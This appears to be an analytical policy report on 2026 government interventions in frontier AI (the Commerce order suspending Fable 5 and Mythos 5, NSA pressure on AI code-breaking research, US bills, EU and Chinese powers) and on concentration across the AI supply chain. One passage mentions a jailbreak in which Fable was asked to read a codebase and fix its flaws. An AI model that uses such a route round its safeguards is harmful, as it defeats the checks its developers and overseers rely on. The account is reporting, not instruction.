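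Neither explanation comes from Anthropic. Fines alone are a weak explanation, because the Act did not let the European Commission impose them on developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Ilves's comparison with Britain is more persuasive. Britain's AI Security Institute could test a dangerous model securely and already worked closely with American officials, and it tested Mythos Preview. The EU had legal authority but no comparable laboratory.

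On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit more organisations to Glasswing. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU negotiated access to the newer Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, early that month. The agreement seems to have had little immediate effect. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was still hoping on 1 July for more talks about getting Mythos through Glasswing, and said the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

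Until June, Anthropic could keep the EU waiting with little harm to itself. EU officials could regulate a model sold in Europe, but they could not order a company to sell it there.

### The June order and the Fable directive

On the day Anthropic announced the expansion, the White House published an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It asks developers to voluntarily show certain powerful models to the government before showing them to other trusted partners. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly.

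Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national" in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model related to Mythos 5 but with stronger safeguards, to the public three days earlier. The stated reason was concern about "emerging and foundational technologies", a category in American export law. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

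According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too.

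Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. An export rule aimed at foreigners therefore cut off Americans too. Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable had been on sale for only three days, so that figure presumably counts everyone who could have used it rather than those who did. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the directive an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A developer that could do this could keep serving Americans under another such order, which would make it easier for Washington to cut off foreigners alone.

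The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order. According to the German Marshall Fund, Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, but these were the company's own tests. Anthropic also added new filters before Fable returned, either because the safeguards had a weakness worth fixing or because officials wanted a concession before they would lift the controls.

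Mythos 5 became available again on 30 June to a small, pre-approved group of American agencies and Glasswing participants, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. The government's concerns also affected OpenAI, which had to release GPT-5.6 in stages that month, according to Axios.

In this episode the government used a single letter to force Anthropic to shut down two models. Anthropic complied within hours but said publicly that the order was wrong. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Most of the immediate harm fell on Anthropic and its customers, though the shutdown lasted less than three weeks.

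### How allies responded

The order did not exempt Britain, despite its close ties with American officials. Its wording covered even the British staff of the AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Within a week, more than 100 senior security experts from America and allied countries had signed an open letter asking the American government to lift the restrictions.

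Trump did not try to reassure the allies, telling Axios that America's problem was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way in business. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that trusted partners help design the controls, so that they would apply similar standards instead of having rules imposed on them. European leaders met Amodei and the heads of other laboratories at the G7 summit in France that month but, according to RUSI, did not discuss the directive.

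European governments and companies also announced plans to depend less on American technology. The European Commission announced a package of measures for "technological sovereignty", and a group of British companies that included BAE Systems said it would design a fully sovereign frontier model. France's domestic intelligence agency said it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product, and its German counterpart also changed supplier. The German Marshall Fund sees these decisions as part of the same movement. But intelligence agencies seldom replace such systems within weeks, so the French and German agencies had probably begun looking for new suppliers before June.

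In late June, while Fable was still unavailable, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains and critical minerals. They trusted Washington less but had no better partner for chips. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, said governments had decided to work with American suppliers where possible and "build around what we can't". The German Marshall Fund says trust between American and European cyber experts still stayed strong because they had spent years running operations and sharing intelligence together.

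### The NSA and code-breaking research

The government's next known intervention was less public. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies told the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these companies and, to a lesser extent, Google believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough compute, though they had not done so. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it.

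VandeHei found it unclear whether every laboratory complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said that all three had paused, Anthropic from October and Google from November. They also said that the NSA was considering further rules. Researchers doing sensitive work on cryptography would need American security clearances, the agency would see important findings first, and commercial users would find it harder to search for weaknesses with AI. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

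On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that did not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. They planned to move their own systems to such cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned. They warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads this as resistance to limits on American research.

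The companies' united front ended the next day, when OpenAI's Sam Altman said in a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work happened and who saw the results. The White House had meanwhile circulated the joint statement with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

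If the unnamed sources are right, the NSA got three of the world's richest companies to stop a line of research without a known legal order. It could do this partly because the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's product in June, which gave the companies good reason not to treat a request as optional. But the NSA also depended on the companies, since it learned of these discoveries from them.

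The pause reportedly delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. One of Reuters' sources compared this with estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind, in which case the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. The comparison is rough because the 90-day estimate covers models in general, and nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how far they have got with code-breaking. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies would continue the research.

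Banks and ministries in allied countries use much of the same cryptography. Neither Washington nor the companies had publicly identified the weak standards, so allies had to take the Americans' word for how urgent the danger was. Foreign cryptographers who work for American laboratories could also lose access to their own research if the NSA classified it.

### Three bills before Congress

VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. Some members of Congress want to put such powers into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

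| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule on release | Officials can block a dangerous model | A company needs approval first | A model must meet government standards, and officials can block it |
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
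| Status | Revised House bill | Senate bill | Discussion draft in the House |

Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a formal version of what the administration already does. Under any of the three, developers would mainly gain rules they could read in advance and challenge in court. SAFE would extend the government's power the most. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grew. SAFE would therefore cover the unreleased models that give a laboratory's own staff an advantage over everyone else.

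Most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, the doubling time given in Mozilla's report, it would grow almost tenfold in those 18 months.

None of the proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then take control, which may help, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. FRONTIER has also lost bipartisan support. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance,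 2026) describes the July version, which two Republicans proposed with Trahan to replace differing state rules. Her revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, and neither Republican's name is on it.

Companies are trying to influence the result. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The bill fits poorly with Anthropic's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but Anthropic had just lost a product to an unexplained order and so had reason to want tight limits on that power.

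### Chinese companies and the party

China's Communist Party does not need a new law to direct an AI company, but the companies have interests of their own. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, although regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days, regulators ordered Chinese app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later, after Didi had left the New York exchange, they fined it $1.2 billion.

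China's AI developers want the best chips they can get, while Beijing also wants customers for Chinese chipmakers. Beijing has mostly prevailed, as when it limited imports of Nvidia's H200s. This policy has left developers with less computing power at home, which makes it harder for the country to catch up.

Chinese companies and officials also have different interests in open models, which win developers foreign users but give officials less control. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro soon after Beijing proposed export controls. Officials may have approved of the release or not yet decided to prevent such releases, so it does not show that the company could defy the government. Companies and officials argue mostly in private, so companies may win more concessions than outsiders can see.

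RUSI expects American restrictions to make Chinese open models more attractive to developing countries, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese government could not switch off Singapore's copy of Qwen as the US government switched off Fable, though it could stop the supply of newer versions.

### The European Union's legal powers

The EU has published rules for what Washington does under a classified threshold. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand information and documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer can see in advance what officials may ask for and on what grounds.

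RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it also regulates them. They may be franker with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but can't fine anyone. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. Ilves recommends that the EU build a secure laboratory and a confidential route for testing models with dangerous hacking abilities. This would remove one reason to keep such models out of Europe, though it would not override an American order to do so.

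European law can therefore require a company that sells in Europe to open its records, but the company may then release its next model there late or not at all. In July, when Regnier said that European law was "not up for negotiation", the Commission was negotiating for a model that the law could not oblige Anthropic to provide.

Some American companies have tried to reassure European customers. After Trump announced worldwide tariffs in 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. The promise has some value, but a lawsuit can take months, and Fable became unavailable in one evening.

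Europe and other allies have some bargaining power. The German Marshall Fund points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control essential parts of the chip supply chain, and that export controls on frontier AI would not work without them. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could threaten to withhold these machines, but American laboratories would be affected only as their existing chips aged, and Europe would also run short of new chips.

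## Whether wider access breaks up the market or leaves it concentrated

When the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable in June, customers who could easily switch to another developer's model had less to lose. Wider access should give customers more models to choose from, but competing models can still depend on a few companies' chips and data centres.

### Why AI favours large companies

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why the market for general-purpose models could shrink to a few developers. Training a model costs the same however many customers it attracts, and serving one more customer costs little. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and $1 to run for each unit of work. A company that sells four billion units must charge $1.50 per unit to cover its costs, while one that sells 500 million must charge $5. Economists call this advantage economies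 of scale. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because the same model can check code, edit a report and plan a holiday.

Rising training costs make the advantage larger. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year. If that continued while customers' spending only doubled each year, a market that could support ten frontier developers would support four or five after two years. But revenue can grow faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This is only one company, and some of its growth may have come at competitors' expense.

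Large companies also have an advantage in data and talent. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while many websites now block other developers from collecting their content. Conversations with users help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users, though Korinek and Vipra don't think such data are the main source of improvement. They consider other network effects weaker than on a social network, because ChatGPT doesn't become directly more useful to one person when another joins. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022, which left fewer to train the next generation at universities.

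### Falling prices and easy switching

So far, these advantages have not given any one developer lasting control. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding. People comparing answers from the first- and fifth-ranked models could be expected to prefer the first-ranked model's only about 57 percent of the time. Meanwhile, OpenAI had cut its price for generating text by 92 percent.

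The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief from an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period, or by roughly half each year. The number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and each typically held that position for only a few months.

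Open weights add to the pressure on prices because any hosting company can offer the same model. Distillation lets a newcomer build a competitive model for less. A business that uses models through a standard interface may be able to switch by changing a few lines of code, but switching is harder if its AI agents are deeply connected to its systems. Consumers are also less likely to switch, partly because a flat monthly subscription discourages them from paying for a second service.

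A task can cost more even when the price per token (a unit of text) falls. The OECD warns that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price per token halves but an agent uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs ten times as much. Computing has also become more expensive, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

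Price competition could eventually reduce the number of competitors. Korinek and Vipra noted that in 2024 the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, leaving little to pay for training. Many digital platforms went through a similar period of losses until most competitors gave up and the survivors could charge more. Good open models would limit how much the surviving AI companies could raise prices, but only if someone kept paying to train new ones.

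### Concentration at each layer

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, it rises to 3,400. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 before the merger and 2.9 after it. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

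In an August 2026 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu applied the index to each layer of the AI industry. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI processor, advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into a working chip, and lithography prints the circuits.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
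| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

The market is therefore much more concentrated in chipmaking than in models. The study gives no index for AI chips, but it reports that one company supplies about 86 percent of them. That share alone would add 7,396 points to the index. Narrow layers of the supply chain can also limit production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processors, held back AI chip production in 2025.

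The index treats every company as independent, which makes the model market look more competitive than it is. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, for example, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power. An investor in two developers may have less reason to want a price war between them.

### What the usage figures leave out

The figure for model use is a snapshot from 20 July 2026 of OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. The figure probably makes the market look less concentrated than it is, because people who want to compare or switch models have a particular reason to use such a service. It also leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy directly from a developer. Akimitsu acknowledges that it is only a proxy for the whole market.

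It also measures activity rather than revenue. If cheap models did two-thirds of the work on a service and expensive ones cost ten times as much for the same amount of work, the cheap models would bring in only about a sixth of the revenue.

At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent, according to data that Korinek and Vipra cite. Those three shares alone give a concentration index of 2,470. Microsoft's products relied on OpenAI's models, and counting the two companies as one raises the index to 4,810. The market has changed a great deal since then, but the OECD says that data on market shares are still hard to obtain. Spending could be concentrated in OpenAI and Anthropic even while people use cheap open models for more of their work.

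In the OpenRouter data, activity is spread across many developers but concentrated in two countries. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity and American developers for 33 percent. The index is about 5,400 when calculated by country, compared with 1,150 by company.

These figures don't show how much American companies use Chinese models, because they cover the service's customers everywhere. The House report's examples show that large American businesses use these models, but not for how much of their work. Sales figures would miss much of this use too, because a company that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own servers pays the developer nothing and sends no requests through OpenRouter.

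### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, largely in chips of its own design, and Meta about a tenth. Depending on how the other three split the rest of the 71 percent, the five would contribute roughly 1,160 to 1,470 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of ownership, which adds up the squares of percentage shares. Smaller owners would probably add little, so AI compute is about as concentrated as cloud computing in general.

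Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. A small owner can therefore have much more compute than a year ago but a smaller share of the total.

Owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading laboratories used at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips:

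| Laboratory | Estimated use | Plausible range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | Parent company |
| SpaceX's xAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million | Own data centres |

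Together they used about 6.1 million, less than a third of the roughly 20 million sold by then. The rest were running other companies' models, recommending videos and advertisements, or not yet installed. This left room for smaller developers and for companies that host open models.

The room for smaller companies may shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the total triples, which would give them about 80 percent within five years. Those growth rates may not last, because chipmakers would struggle to keep up, but the two companies could outbid smaller ones for chips well before then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

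Renting also makes the leading laboratories depend on their competitors. Google supplies Anthropic, which competes with Google's own DeepMind. Anthropic has also agreed to rent one of xAI's data centres, Colossus 1, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would lose a lot of money, and Anthropic has protected itself by using several suppliers. A start-up with one cloud provider and a small budget has less protection.

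### Who gains when models are free

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people usually buy more of the other. Suppose a task costs $6 in computing plus a $4 fee to the model's developer. A free model cuts the price from $10 to $6 and eliminates the developer's income from the fee. If customers then buy twice as many tasks, sales of computing double.

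The large cloud companies are well placed to benefit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that they host open-weight models as well as models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They usually have to share the income from a closed model with its developer. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded 20 percent of the revenue from Microsoft-hosted products based on its models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Hosts often owe no such payment for an open model, though competition may lead them to pass much of the saving to customers.

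Nvidia's reliance on a few large customers also helps to explain its support for the open-weights letter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites the company's disclosures that four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue. The largest buyers include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which design their own AI chips and could one day stop buying Nvidia's. If thousands of businesses ran open models on their own servers, Nvidia would depend less on these companies.

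Meta gave away Llama for a different commercial reason. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta earned its money from advertising, so a free model did not undercut its main business. The first Llama was also well behind the leading models, so few customers would have paid for it. The licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept other large social networks from benefiting.

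Cloud and chip companies gain from openness only up to a point. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest users of rented computing, and they would rent fewer chips for training if free models took most of their revenue. The suppliers probably do best when open models are good enough to attract many new customers but closed models still earn enough to pay for the next generation. In that case, some profit moves from model developers to the owners of data centres and chip designs, who have fewer competitors.

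### Supply cut-offs and easier oversight

CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) warns that a near-monopoly in any layer of the AI industry could weaken a government's ability to protect national security, because the government might not dare let the dominant company fail. Dependence on one supplier also creates a single point of failure. A hospital may be able to replace one closed model with another in a day, but both models are likely to need chips packaged by TSMC.

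Losing the supply of an input can do more harm than a rise in its price. Akimitsu shows this with a standard result in economics. When an input's price rises slightly, the product's cost rises by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. If gallium, a metal used in electronics, made up 0.01 percent of a chip's cost, a 10 percent rise in its price would raise that cost by only 0.001 percent. But if the chip could not be made without gallium, losing the supply would stop production.

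China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Western countries could recover gallium from the ore that their aluminium industry already processes, but they would need to install equipment first. Companies have had little reason to invest, because Chinese producers could undercut them. Governments can offer a guaranteed price or keep a reserve. Both options cost money even if China never stops exports again.

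Concentration also makes oversight easier. American chip controls depend on how few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that print them. If a dozen countries had their own versions of ASML and TSMC, an accident at one factory would matter less, but American export licences would also matter less. Officials can inspect five laboratories more easily than 500, and five companies may find it easier to agree on safety practices.

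Restricting a model's release for security reasons can reduce competition. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models may favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. Project Glasswing gave some organisations better tools for finding security flaws, so a small security company outside it could lose business. Korinek and Vipra recommend giving outsiders quick access to the best models, but they accept that safety may have to take priority if the models become dangerous enough. An independent panel could choose the early users and include smaller companies, which would limit the commercial advantage without releasing the weights.

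### What competition authorities have done

Since 2025, competition authorities have mostly studied partnerships between AI developers and larger technology companies. The US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report that year on deals between cloud providers and developers, after opening an inquiry in January 2024 into Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. A large company can therefore gain influence over a developer without triggering merger rules.

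Authorities have also looked at how AI services reach customers. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that shut competing chatbots out of WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. The French authority has consulted on chatbots, including their integration into large companies' existing services. ICLE, a competition policy research centre, addressed this integration in its response. A new developer with a good, cheap model may still struggle to reach people who already use a competitor's messaging app or office software.

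The OECD recommends making it easier for AI systems to work together and examining partnerships that could lock in customers. It warns that acting too early may discourage innovation and that acting too late may leave dominant companies in place. CNAS wants the American government to say how much concentration it will accept and when AI companies may share safety information. Clearer rules might also help laboratories that want to slow AI development together but fear breaking competition law.

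Akimitsu argues that competition law can't reach the most concentrated layers because foreign companies or governments control them. That claim is too broad, since Nvidia is American and the US Justice Department investigated its purchase of Run:ai, a company that helps customers use chips more efficiently. But a court can't create a competitor to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Governments that want one would have to help pay for it and then wait years for it to catch up.
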